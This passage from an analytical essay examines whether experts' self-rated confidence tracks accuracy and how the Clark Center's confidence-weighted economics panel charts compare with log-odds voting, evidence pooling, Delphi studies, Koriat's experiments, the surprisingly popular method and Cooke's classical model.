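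In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts how likely repeats of well-known mouse experiments were to give statistically significant results again, and how likely the effects were to be at least as large. The experts also rated their confidence in each forecast. On average they put the chance of a significant result at 75 percent, but none of the five experiments with published results succeeded by either standard. The experts' mean Brier score was 0.40, so they would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

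More confident forecasts tended to be less accurate. The correlation between confidence and the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts, was 0.20 overall and 0.36 for forecasts about statistical significance. In forecasts about effect sizes, people with low confidence were more likely to answer exactly 50 percent, much as panelists tend to give low ratings when they answer "uncertain".

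These results don't prove that confidence is generally a bad sign, because all five experiments failed. The more strongly researchers predicted success, the worse they scored. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 when the experiment fails and 0.01 when it succeeds, and lower is better. If all five had succeeded, the most optimistic researchers would have scored best. Since every outcome was the same, we can't tell whether the researchers could distinguish good experiments from bad ones.

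*Forecasting Social Science* analyzes 53,298 forecasts for all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024, and compares them with results from 66 projects. The average forecast predicted the actual effect well, though forecasters tended to overestimate its size. Forecasters who knew the field were no more accurate, and those who were more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate. Results might differ so much between studies because confident people lean more strongly toward the common view, which would make them more accurate when that view is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

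Self-ratings may track accuracy better when people rate a specific skill that the task requires. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people judged whether published research claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Their accuracy had no detectable relationship with their education, publications or experience, but it was moderately related to their self-rated expertise in statistics. More accurate participants were also more likely to mention that a claim was outside their field.

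### Scoring the panel's past votes

Scoring the panel's old votes could settle whether confidence tracks accuracy, but the usual objection is that most of the interesting ones can't be checked against an outcome. In the vote on the 2009 stimulus act, for example, we know what unemployment was at the end of 2010, but nobody will ever observe what it would have been without the act.

Of the 396 questions that Sievertsen and Smith studied, about 240 remain after excluding the 40 percent that depend on value judgments. Many of those are about causes, so perhaps a few dozen have an answer that most economists would now accept. That is a small number for testing whether confidence tracks accuracy. If answers rated 8 were right 70 percent of the time and answers rated 4 were right 60 percent of the time, reliably detecting the difference would take about 350 independent votes at each rating. Forty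 economists voting on one statement don't count as forty independent votes, because if the common view is wrong, most of them will be wrong together.

The center could add more statements by asking economists, preferably people who weren't on the panel at the time, which old ones they now consider true. This survey would measure agreement with later opinion, and later economists may be just as divided on many statements. It would still allow a partial test of "uncertain" votes. If nearly all the panelists who took a side on a statement turned out to be right, those who answered "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 were probably too sure that the question was open.

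A panel can also score its members by how close they are to the consensus, which doesn't require any outcomes. In the forecasting tournament, this was the best predictor of accuracy apart from accuracy itself. But Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that such scores may miss accurate people with unusual views, and the consensus in their setting was usually good. On a panel where many members trained at the same few universities, a shared mistake would raise the scores of everyone who made it.

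Better evidence would be easier to collect from now on. The center could occasionally ask panelists to estimate a number that official statistics will later reveal, such as next year's unemployment rate, and to give a range and their confidence in it. After a few dozen such questions, the center could see whether economists who rate their confidence highly are better at judging how much they know. This wouldn't show how well they judge the effects of a tariff, but it would be the first direct check on how panelists use their confidence ratings.

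## How confidence weighting changes a panel's result

Nobody has shown that the panel's ratings track accuracy, but the center already uses them to weight the votes in the second chart of each poll. To find an option's share in that chart, the Clark Center adds up the ratings of the panelists who chose it and divides by the sum of everyone's ratings:

share of an option = sum of the ratings of those who chose it ÷ sum of all ratings

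Unlike the confidence-weighted chart, the unweighted chart counts members who didn't answer, so the difference between the two is only partly due to confidence weighting.

Suppose a panel has ten members. Four agree with a statement and give confidence ratings of 6, 7, 7 and 8. Three are uncertain, with ratings of 2, 3 and 4. One disagrees, with a rating of 3, and two don't answer.

| | Share of all ten members | Share of the eight who answered | Share weighted by confidence |
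|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Uncertain | 30% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Disagree | 10% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Did not answer | 20% | | |

The center publishes the equivalent of the first and last columns. Between them, "agree" gains 30 points, 10 from dropping the two silent members and 20 from weighting by confidence. "Uncertain" gains 7.5 points from dropping the silent members and loses 15 from the weighting, so the two published charts show a fall of only 7.5 points, half the effect of the weighting.

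In the poll on the Department of Education, where four of 45 economists didn't answer, leaving them out raises every share by about a tenth before confidence comes into it. The effect is often bigger. On the average question that Sievertsen and Smith studied, 17.5 percent of the panel gave no opinion or no answer, and leaving them out raises the other shares by about a fifth. ("No opinion" has its own share in the unweighted chart, but it comes without a rating, so it can't have any weight in the other one.)

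### The effect on 7,024 votes

The table of 7,024 votes in the section on how economists use the scale includes only votes for one of the five answers, so it gives an idea of how much the ratings matter by themselves.

| Vote | Share of votes | Mean confidence | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 19.2% | 8.2 | 26.5% |
| Agree | 41.3% | 5.6 | 39.0% |
| Uncertain | 20.9% | 4.3 | 15.3% |
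| Disagree | 14.1% | 5.5 | 13.3% |
| Strongly disagree | 4.5% | 7.8 | 6.0% |

Confidence weighting increases an option's share if its voters are more confident than average and reduces it if they are less confident. The average rating across all votes is 5.9. "Uncertain" votes average 4.3, so the option keeps 73 percent of its unweighted share. Plain "agree" also loses a little of its share.

Weighting hardly changes which side is ahead. Among the economists who took a side, 76.5 percent agreed or strongly agreed before weighting and 77.3 percent after. But weighting makes the panel look more sure. Strong votes in either direction rise from 24 to 32 percent of the total, and the "uncertain" share falls by more than a quarter. Weighting counts the strength of strong voters' opinions twice, because they choose "strongly" and also give high confidence ratings.

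These pooled figures are only an illustration, because the center weights each question separately, and they probably exaggerate the usual effect on "uncertain". Suppose ten economists all strongly agree with one statement, with confidence ratings of 9. On a second statement, five are uncertain with ratings of 4 and five agree with ratings of 5. If we pool the twenty votes, weighting lowers the "uncertain" share from 25 percent to about 15. If we weight each question separately, the share stays at zero on the first and falls from 50 to 44 percent on the second. "Uncertain" votes are common on hard questions, where everyone's ratings tend to be low, so in a real poll the other votes they are weighted against are less confident than those in the pooled table.

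### Ten times a 1

The formula gives an answer rated 10 ten times the weight of an answer rated 1. Panelists have never said they mean this, and the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the center had labeled the same ten steps 0 to 9, and everyone had picked the same steps, "uncertain" would have 14.1 percent of the weighted total in the table above and "strongly agree" 28.0 percent. With labels from 11 to 20, the same choices would give 18.8 and 21.9 percent.

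The formula also works only if everyone uses the scale alike. If the uncertain member of the invented panel of ten who gave a 2 were instead someone who gives a 9 to everything, her opinion would be the same, but the weighted share of "uncertain" would rise from 22.5 to 34 percent, and "agree" would fall from 70 to about 60. On a panel of 40 whose other members average 5.9, a person who always gives 9 has 3.8 percent of the weight on every question, and a person who always gives 3 has 1.3 percent. We can't tell from either person's ratings which questions they find easy.

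One remedy is to divide each rating by the person's own average. Someone who always gives 9 then has a weight of 1 on every question. If the other seven voters in the example all average 5, the share of "uncertain" is 28 percent, which falls between the two earlier results.

The adjustment can also reverse which of two people has more weight. Ana, from the previous section, gives only 8s and 9s, and Ben gives only 3s and 4s. If she agrees with a statement and rates her confidence 8 while he is uncertain with a 4, the panel's formula gives her two-thirds of their combined weight. If her average is 8.5 and his is 3.5, dividing each rating by that person's average gives Ben 55 percent, because his rating is above his average while hers is below.

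If Ana's ratings are high because she knows more than Ben, dividing discards that information. It is also unfair to an economist who answers only questions in her own field, where high ratings may be justified. The loss is probably small, because people's general level of self-rating predicted their accuracy poorly in the forecasting tournament, but nobody has checked this for the panel.

Dividing each expert's confidence ratings by that expert's own average wouldn't do much to change the weight of "uncertain" votes. The Clark Center's *Chad Syverson* page lists 29 rated votes by the Chicago economist from about the start of 2024 to early 2025. His ratings average 5.3, almost the same as the panel's median ratings on those questions, so he seems to use the scale in an ordinary way. His seven "uncertain" votes average 3.9. After the adjustment, they would still count for only 73 percent of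 his typical vote, the same as in the pooled table. The adjustment removes differences between experts, but "uncertain" votes have low ratings mostly because experts rate their confidence lower when they give that answer.

Sievertsen and Smith suggest in the Economics Observatory's *How can we give women equal voice in economics?* that the organizers consider dropping the confidence weights, because weighting favors men's opinions.

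### Weights for yes-or-no votes

The best weights are known for a simple case. A group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is right, and both are equally likely beforehand. Members vote independently, and each member's probability *p* of voting for the right option is known. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) give the same rule for this case. Each vote gets a weight proportional to the log-odds of its being right, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the option with the larger total wins. The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

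*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with three students judging a suspect. One thinks he is innocent and has a 76 percent chance of being right. The other two think he is guilty, but each has only a 51 percent chance of being right. The first student's vote gets a weight of 1.15 and the others get 0.04 each, so the group should say "innocent", with about 75 percent confidence. If we use the percentages themselves as weights, as the panel does with its ratings, "guilty" wins by 102 to 76. This happens even though the students know exactly how reliable they are, because a vote that is right 51 percent of the time is barely better than a guess but still gets a weight of 51.

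Shapley and Grofman give an example with five judges, two of whom are right 90 percent of the time and three 60 percent. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than one of the best judges alone. With log-odds weights, each of the two best judges counts about 5.4 times as much as each of the others. The two best judges then decide the result when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't. This raises the group's accuracy to 92.7 percent.

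Many other weights do equally well. The same option would win every time whether the two best judges had 26 percent of the weight each or 47 percent each. But if those two voted yes and the others no, a chart like the center's would show 52 percent in favor with the first set of weights and 94 percent with the second. Neither figure is the probability that "yes" is right, which is 96 percent in this case. The theorem only determines which option wins, so it gives little support to any particular set of published percentages.

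The rule gives no weight to a judge who is right half the time, because her odds of being right are 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Dietrich showed in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (2006) that the same formula applies when people state the probability that a claim is true, as long as they are well calibrated and have independent evidence. An expert who says 0.5 then adds nothing to the panel's result, however much she has read.

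Dietrich's result also covers other kinds of answers, including "I don't know". An answer's weight depends on how much more likely the person is to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. If an economist is equally likely to vote "uncertain" either way, her vote should not change our belief in the claim, whether she rates her confidence 1 or 10. But if, for example, she were too polite to disagree and voted "uncertain" on 30 percent of false claims and only 20 percent of true ones, her "uncertain" would be mild evidence against a claim and would reduce its odds by a third.

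All of this requires knowing how accurate people are. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) treats estimating that accuracy from past answers as a separate and harder problem. The panel has no past answers to use, so it has to rely on confidence ratings instead.

### Weights for amounts of evidence

A weight of zero seems strange for someone who has studied a question for years and concluded that it is evenly balanced. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that gives such a person a lot of influence. In its starting example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10, so both put the chance of heads at 0.3. Babic and colleagues would combine the evidence, giving 33 heads in 110 tosses, instead of averaging the two opinions.

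If the two people have no evidence in common and started out knowing nothing, this amounts to an average of their probabilities, weighted by each person's number of observations. The panel uses the same kind of formula but weights by self-rated confidence instead of evidence.

The two theories can give very different results. Suppose expert A has seen 4 successes in 5 trials and puts the chance of success at 0.8, while expert B has seen 50 in 100 and puts it at 0.5.

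| Rule | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.39 + 0 = 1.39, converted back to a probability | 0.8 |
| Plain average | (0.8 + 0.5)/2 | 0.65 |
| Pooled counts | (4 + 50)/(5 + 100) | 0.514 |

B's hundred trials make no difference under the first rule and almost settle the matter under the third. (If both experts start from Beta(1, 1), as with the coins earlier, A's own estimate drops to 0.71, but the pooled figure is still 0.514.)

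The rules suit different questions. Pooled counts are right for estimating the chance that the next trial will succeed. Babic and colleagues point out that if two people have each seen 100 successes in 1,000 trials, the chance of another success is still about 10 percent, whereas multiplying their odds would give about 1 percent. But if the heads of marketing, finance and operations each think their company has a 97 percent chance of breaking even next year, for largely separate reasons, we should be surer than any one of them. Averaging would still give 97 percent. If their reasons were independent, and break-even and a loss were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds rule would give 99.997 percent.

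A statement such as "the tolls will substantially increase traffic outside the toll zone" looks like the second kind of question, because it is either true or false. B's balanced evidence does little to show which, but it could still matter because it helps show how far to trust A's evidence. Suppose each trial is a study, and a success is a study that supports the statement. For a lead of 4 to 1 to justify A's 0.8, each study has to point the right way about 61 percent of the time. If the statement were true, we would then expect about 64 of the 105 studies to support it, but only 54 do. More likely, studies of this kind are barely better than a coin toss, in which case A should move most of the way back to 0.5.

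### When experts share their evidence

Both calculations assume that A and B saw different trials. If A's five trials were among B's hundred, B already knows everything A knows, and the right answer is 0.5. Pooling the counts without noticing the overlap gives 0.514, a small error, but the log-odds rule still gives 0.8.

The log-odds rule overstates certainty when experts share evidence, and the error grows with the number of experts. Two economists who have read the same paper and both put a claim at 0.8 should stay at 0.8 when they compare notes, but the rule takes them to 0.94. Forty economists at 0.6 would end up more than 99.9999 percent sure. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists diagnosing a patient from one X-ray. If the image is poor, they will all tend to make the same mistake, and at worst their combined opinion is worth no more than a single one. Dietrich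 calls the assumption of independence "quite radical" because it requires that people's evidence not overlap at all. Economists on the panel have mostly read the same studies, so their evidence does overlap.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, one has to know what each person has seen. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Ahmed and Beatrice are hiring a television producer. Ahmed knows eight of the producer's shows, six of them successful, and Beatrice knows eight, two of them successful. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, they estimate the chance that the next show succeeds at 0.7 and 0.3, which average to 0.5. Then they compare lists and find that they share two shows, both failures. Counting those shows only once leaves eight successes and six failures, which raises the estimate to 0.56.

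Overlap in what experts have seen matters most when their estimates are near 0.5. Suppose two experts have each seen five successes and five failures, so both say 0.5. If they saw the same successes but different failures, their pooled record is 5 successes in 15 trials, or 0.33. If they saw the same failures but different successes, it is 0.67. By the formulas in the paper, the pooled estimate for two equally informed experts who both say 0.9 must fall between about 0.82 and 0.95. So two "uncertain" votes, even with accurate confidence ratings, leave a wider range of possible group answers than two confident votes.

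As a rough solution for votes, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting the voters into blocs that tend to vote alike, working out how accurate each bloc is as a unit, and giving the log-odds weights to the blocs. On the panel, the blocs might be economists who trained in the same department or rely on the same few papers. The center doesn't publish the data this would require. If the whole panel is close to being one bloc, reweighting its members can't help much.

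### What a rating would have to measure

The log-odds theory would justify the panel's weights on "agree" and "disagree" votes if ratings were proportional to the log-odds of being right. This is plausible if a 10 means a 90 percent chance of being right, because a 5 would then mean 75 percent and a 1 about 55 percent, which many people might accept. But if a 10 means 99 percent, a 5 would have to mean 91 percent, which seems too high for a middling rating. In either case, "uncertain" votes should have no weight.

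Under the evidence theory, ratings would have to be proportional to the amount of separate evidence behind each answer, in units that all experts share. "Uncertain" votes could then have a lot of weight. But a scale from 1 to 10 is too short. B has twenty times as much evidence as A, and B's rating can be at most ten times A's, which would put their combined estimate at 0.527 instead of 0.514. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if B had seen thousands of trials. The theory also requires experts to report probabilities, whereas the panel collects votes.

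Philosophers who study weighted averages have usually treated the weight as a measure of trust that comes from outside the calculation. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) proposes a more definite meaning for the case of two people. Under certain assumptions, the weight you give another person can equal the probability that she backs a claim when it is true minus the probability that she backs it when it is false. Someone who agrees with 80 percent of true statements and 30 percent of false ones would have a weight of 0.5. One could measure this from her past votes, but it describes her reliability, which may have little to do with the confidence rating she chooses for each new statement.

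The center's methodology page presents the weights as a reporting convention and doesn't claim that they make the result more accurate. On that reading, the weighted chart shows how the panel's stated confidence is spread across the options, and the formula needs no further justification. But most readers probably take the weighted result as the better estimate, which makes a vote like Hoxby's on New York's tolls a problem. She was uncertain because there were no good estimates. The panel's formula gives her vote the maximum weight, but it should have none under the first theory, because it favors neither side, and very little under the second, because there is hardly any evidence behind it.

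## Whether confidence weighting makes group answers more accurate

If weighting by confidence made groups right more often, it wouldn't matter much that neither theory justifies the weight on Hoxby's vote. Researchers have tested this since the 1960s, using questions whose answers they knew or could wait for. Their results are hard to compare because some compared confident members with unconfident ones, while others compared confident members with the best individual. The relevant comparison for the Clark Center's two charts is between a group's confidence-weighted answers and the same group's answers when everyone counts equally.

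### Self-ratings in the early Delphi studies

In an early experiment at the RAND Corporation, where the Delphi method originated, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg computed a group's consensus using its members' ratings of their own competence (*Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, 1964).

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a larger series of ten experiments, run in 1968 with UCLA students in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people. The students estimated facts from almanacs, such as the number of votes Kennedy won in Texas in 1960. In several of the experiments they also rated either their confidence or their competence on each question, usually from 1 to 5. Subgroups of students who rated themselves highly were never more accurate than the whole group, although Dalkey had expected them to be. The correlation between a student's confidence and accuracy was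 0.65 in one group and 0.07 in another.

Self-ratings can be too weakly linked to accuracy for a subgroup chosen by self-rating to beat the whole group. Averaging cancels out people's random errors, but less well with fewer people. If the errors are independent, the average of 10 people has twice the error variance of the average of 20 equally accurate people. The chosen 10 would need individual error variances half as large to match the full group.

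The group's average rating on a question was more useful. When two groups answered the same 20 questions, their average ratings correlated at 0.81, so the ratings measured something about the questions as well as about the students. Groups also made smaller errors on questions where their average rating was higher. When answers were moderately close together, the group's median was typically off by a factor of about 1.9 for average ratings between 2.5 and 3, and by about 1.4 for ratings of 3 or more. The pattern reversed on questions with widely scattered answers, which Dalkey attributed to the small sample.

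*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) examined whether groups' self-ratings tracked the accuracy of their forecasts. In the study, 151 students predicted economic, political and other figures up to about six months ahead, and 32 of the 40 questions could later be scored. The correlation between a group's average self-rating and its error was −0.60 for these forecasts, compared with −0.46 for almanac questions.

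This kind of result supports using the panel's average confidence to decide which statements to trust the group on. Weighting by confidence instead uses the ratings to decide which economists to trust on a given statement, and the ratings of Dalkey's students failed at that. If economists are like the students, the median confidence that the center lists for each poll may be more useful than the weighted chart. But almanac questions differ a lot in difficulty, and everyone can tell that the population of France is easier than the length of its canals. It is less clear that economists can rank policy statements by difficulty.

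RAND's researchers later became more optimistic about choosing subgroups by self-rating. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran devoted a RAND report to it, *The Delphi Method, III*, in November 1969. *Group Judgment Technology*, a summary of the program from a few years later, lists selecting more competent subgroups this way among the changes that improved estimates far more than anonymous feedback had. It also describes the link between an individual's self-rated competence and accuracy as small but statistically significant.

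Results from other laboratories are mixed. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the Delphi research in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. They cite Best (1974), who found that the subgroup who rated themselves as experts was more accurate than the subgroup who didn't, though this doesn't test the self-rated experts against the full group. They also list four studies that found no relationship between self-ratings and measured expertise, and they advise weighting everyone's final estimate equally.

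Choosing a few people can improve accuracy if they are chosen well. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that the average of three to six chosen experts was almost sure to beat the best individual and regularly beat the average of a much larger crowd. The self-ratings may therefore have been the weak point in Dalkey's experiments.

### Two people and a screen

In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people looked at a pair of briefly flashed images and judged which one contained an odd item. Each decided alone, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When the two could see the odd item about equally well, the pair did better than either person alone, even when they weren't told whether they had been right. When one was much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member.

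Both results follow if people can accurately communicate their confidence but not their visual sensitivity. Suppose each person's confidence is the strength of what they saw divided by their usual amount of visual noise, and the pair chooses the answer held with more confidence. The pair's sensitivity is then the sum of its members' sensitivities divided by √2. Two people with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reach 1.27 together, better than either alone. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, they reach only 0.92. The weaker observer feels sure about as often as seems warranted, but their confidence deserves less weight than their partner's, and the pair has no way to discount it. The pair matches its better member when the worse one is about 41 percent as sensitive.

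*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that combining two people's answers can improve accuracy even if they never talk. Koriat had 38 people do the same task alone and rate their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. He rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, which kept a person who always felt 90 percent sure from dominating. He then sorted the participants into pairs and, for each image, took the more confident member's answer. These answers were right 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the better member of each pair. The method beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs.

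Taking the more confident person's answer gives a small but consistent gain over following one person. Whether this beats a majority vote is less clear. With two people, a vote ties whenever they disagree, and a group that broke ties with a coin toss would be right about 67.4 percent of the time. But when Koriat added a third person and took the most confident of the three answers, accuracy rose only to 71.9 percent. If three people with the same individual accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 75 percent of the time. Real errors overlap because some images are hard for everyone, so the true figure would be lower, though it might still match the accuracy of the most confident answer.

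### Confidence follows the crowd

Koriat's main point was about when the method fails. He reanalyzed two experiments in which people judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. The experiments deliberately included many items that fooled most people. He separated these from the items that most people got right:

| Task | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
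|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, majority right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, majority wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, majority right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, majority wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Following the more confident member worked best when most people were right and worst when most people were wrong, in which case following the less confident member would have been better. Koriat found the same with general-knowledge questions. If two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong.

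He thinks this happens because confidence measures how consistently the clues that come to mind support an answer, and people with similar experience draw on much the same clues. Suppose 70 percent of the clues people have about Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. About 78 percent will answer Sydney. Of those, 44 percent will have had all three clues on their side, compared with 12.5 percent of the people who answer Canberra. So the Sydney voters are surer on average, even without being told what anyone else thinks. If everyone's confidence is the share of their clues that support their answer, weighting by confidence raises Sydney's vote from 78 to 81 percent.

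On this account, confidence weighting mostly pushes a group further in the direction it was already going. The economics panel somewhat fits this pattern, since weighting slightly enlarges the majority among panelists who take a side, and their ratings tend to be higher on questions where they agree. The higher ratings could mean that the evidence is good on those questions, or that economists who trained in the same places think of the same clues.

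Koriat also compared two answers that the same person gave a week apart. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer beat the less confident one by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 when the answers came from two different people. The correlation was 0.63 between one person's two answers and 0.02 between two people's answers. The answers of forty economists who have read the same papers presumably fall somewhere between those two cases.

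Discussion doesn't fix the problem. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) had 80 students judge the lines alone and then agree on an answer in pairs, and ran a similar experiment with true-or-false geography questions. Discussion made answers more accurate on the items most people got right and less accurate on the others, and both effects were larger than those of simply taking the more confident answer. On the misleading items, discussion also made the pairs more confident in their wrong answers. Koriat notes that other researchers found good arguments could outweigh confidence in tasks where one person can demonstrate the right answer to another. Questions about tariff policy don't usually allow that, and the panelists vote separately.

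Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, asked in a comment on Koriat's results in The Psychologist how to tell in advance whether a question is ordinary or misleading. If there were reliable cues, a group could follow its most confident member on ordinary questions and its least confident member on misleading ones.

### Asking people what others will say

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it. The group then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

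Suppose the people who say Sydney expect 95 percent of others to agree. The people who say Canberra know that Sydney is an easy mistake to make, and expect 80 percent of others to say it. The average prediction is that about 92 percent will say Sydney. Only 78 percent do, so Canberra is surprisingly popular, and the method correctly picks it. The method works here because people who know the answer can also predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake expect almost everyone to agree with them.

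The researchers tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and art prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting and about a quarter fewer than confidence-weighted voting. This is probably the most direct evidence that self-rated confidence misses information a group could use.

Forecasting is a harder test, since nobody knows the answer yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied the method to football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when they used only predictions from people who had scored well on a test of expertise.

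The center could ask panelists to predict each other's votes, which would show how often they are surprised. But "uncertain" doesn't fit well with the rule of picking the surprisingly popular answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted. The argument for that rule assumes that one of the answers is true, and "uncertain" is a position on the evidence. If "uncertain" were surprisingly popular, we would learn only that economists have more doubts than their colleagues think.

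### Pushing averages away from 0.5

Organizers of forecasting tournaments can improve the average of many probability forecasts by moving it further from 0.5. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explained why in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*. First, probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0. If the right forecast is 0.95, random errors have more room to pull people down than up, so the average comes out too low. Using the median avoids this. Second, each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, and so sensibly stays closer to 0.5. Averaging keeps that caution, even though the group's combined knowledge justifies much less of it.

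The usual correction multiplies the log-odds of the average by a number *a*. With *a* = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.84, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a version of this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* and tested it on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. It was more accurate than several widely used methods.

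How far to push depends on why people are near the middle. Suppose three forecasters give a claim a probability of 0.8 and three others give it 0.5. The average of the log-odds, converted back to a probability, is 0.67. What the group should say could be quite different:

| What the forecasters know | What the group should say |
|---|---|
| The three at 0.5 know nothing, and the three at 0.8 share the same evidence | 0.8 |
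| The three at 0.5 know nothing, and each of the three at 0.8 has separate evidence | 0.98 |
| The three at 0.5 have seen everything the others have, and more evidence that cancels it out | 0.5 |

The middle row assumes that the claim had an even chance of being true before anyone looked at the evidence. Pushing the average away from 0.5 with *a* = 2 gives 0.8, which is right for the top row, too low for the middle row and wrong for the last.

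Tournament organizers can avoid this problem by estimating *a* from past questions. If events forecast at 0.67 have happened 80 percent of the time, the organizers can correct for that without knowing anyone's reasons. This works on average because, on most tournament questions, the forecasters at 0.5 are roughly the same mix of people who know little and people who find the evidence balanced. The economics panel has no record of outcomes to estimate the correction from, so it would have to find out from each panelist what an "uncertain" vote means. Panelists could show this by rating the weight of evidence, which the present rating doesn't measure, as Thaler's and Hoxby's 10s show.

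### Weighting by the width of a range

Researchers can also infer confidence from a more detailed answer instead of asking for it. In *Expectations*, Rothschild (2012) asked 249 non-experts about the calories in fast food, the price of concert tickets and gasoline, movie earnings, and unemployment. After giving a best estimate, about half of them distributed 100 "likelihoods" over a row of ranges on the screen, which gave him a full probability distribution. The others rated their confidence on a four-point scale and gave a range they were fairly sure contained the answer.

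He then ranked the answers to each question by confidence and by error. Going from the most to the least confident person on the four-point scale raised the error ranking by only about 4 places out of 100, which could easily be chance. Going from the narrowest to the widest distribution raised it by 23 places. When he compared one person's answers to different questions, the difference was about 10 places for the four-point scale and 26 for the distributions. People's stated confidence had some value for telling their own good answers from their bad ones, but almost none for telling one person from another, which a weighted chart depends on.

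Rothschild also built group forecasts by averaging the means of people's distributions, weighting each mean by one over the distribution's variance, so that halving a distribution's width quadruples its weight. He describes these forecasts as more accurate than the standard method, the median of everyone's best estimates. Most of the improvement came from calories, where the weighted forecasts explained 88 percent of the variation in the true answers and the median explained 59 percent. For gasoline prices, the figures were 35 and 31 percent, and for tickets, movies and unemployment the two methods were practically tied. The comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting, because the weighted forecasts also used the distributions instead of the best estimates. His other results suggest that the distributions gave better estimates even before weighting.

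In principle, this approach treats "uncertain" sensibly. An economist who expects traffic to change by between −1 and 1 percent and a colleague whose range is −20 to 20 percent would both vote "uncertain" on whether it will increase, but the first economist's answer contains much more information and would get 400 times the weight. However, the formula would also give more weight to an economist who is wrongly sure, and people's ranges are usually too narrow. In Rothschild's data, ranges that should have contained the truth 80 percent of the time did so about 60 percent of the time.

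### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the *classical model*, a method for combining experts' judgments, around this problem. Risk analysts have used it for questions about volcanoes, sea level and disease. It weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, not by how they rate themselves. The organizers know the answers to these questions or soon will. A typical panel has about 11 experts and 14 test questions, according to *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025).

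For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which the true value should have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values will fall below the lowest number, 45 percent between the lowest and the middle, 45 percent between the middle and the highest, and 5 percent above the highest. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did.

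Suppose two experts, Carla and David, each answer ten test questions. For Carla, one true value falls below her range, eight fall inside (four on each side of her middle number) and one above. For David, three fall below, four inside and three above. Carla's calibration score is about 0.83 and David's is about 0.002.

The *information score* measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with one spread evenly over the whole plausible range. An expert who says that a volcano will produce between zero and an impossibly large amount of ash will be well calibrated but useless, and the information score corrects for that. The score changes slowly, and making the ranges half as wide roughly doubles it.

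An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. So even if David's narrow ranges earn him twice Carla's information score, she still gets about 230 times his weight. The organizers choose the cutoff that makes the combined answer perform best on the test questions, which often leaves several experts with no weight. Of 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006, only 140 had calibration scores above the conventional 5 percent threshold.

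One version of the model brings confidence back in by calculating the information score separately for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on a question she knows little about reduces her own weight on it. Her range acts as a self-rating of confidence, with two safeguards. It can turn out wrong, and it counts only if her ranges on the test questions have been trustworthy. Whether this improves on giving each expert one fixed weight seems to depend on how much training the experts have had in stating probabilities, and the evidence for that is anecdotal.

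### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke compared the methods on those 49 studies, measuring each error as a multiple of the true value. When he gave every expert equal weight, combined their distributions and took the median, the average error was 3.8. With performance weights it was 2.2. When he averaged the experts' middle estimates, the average error was 1,472.

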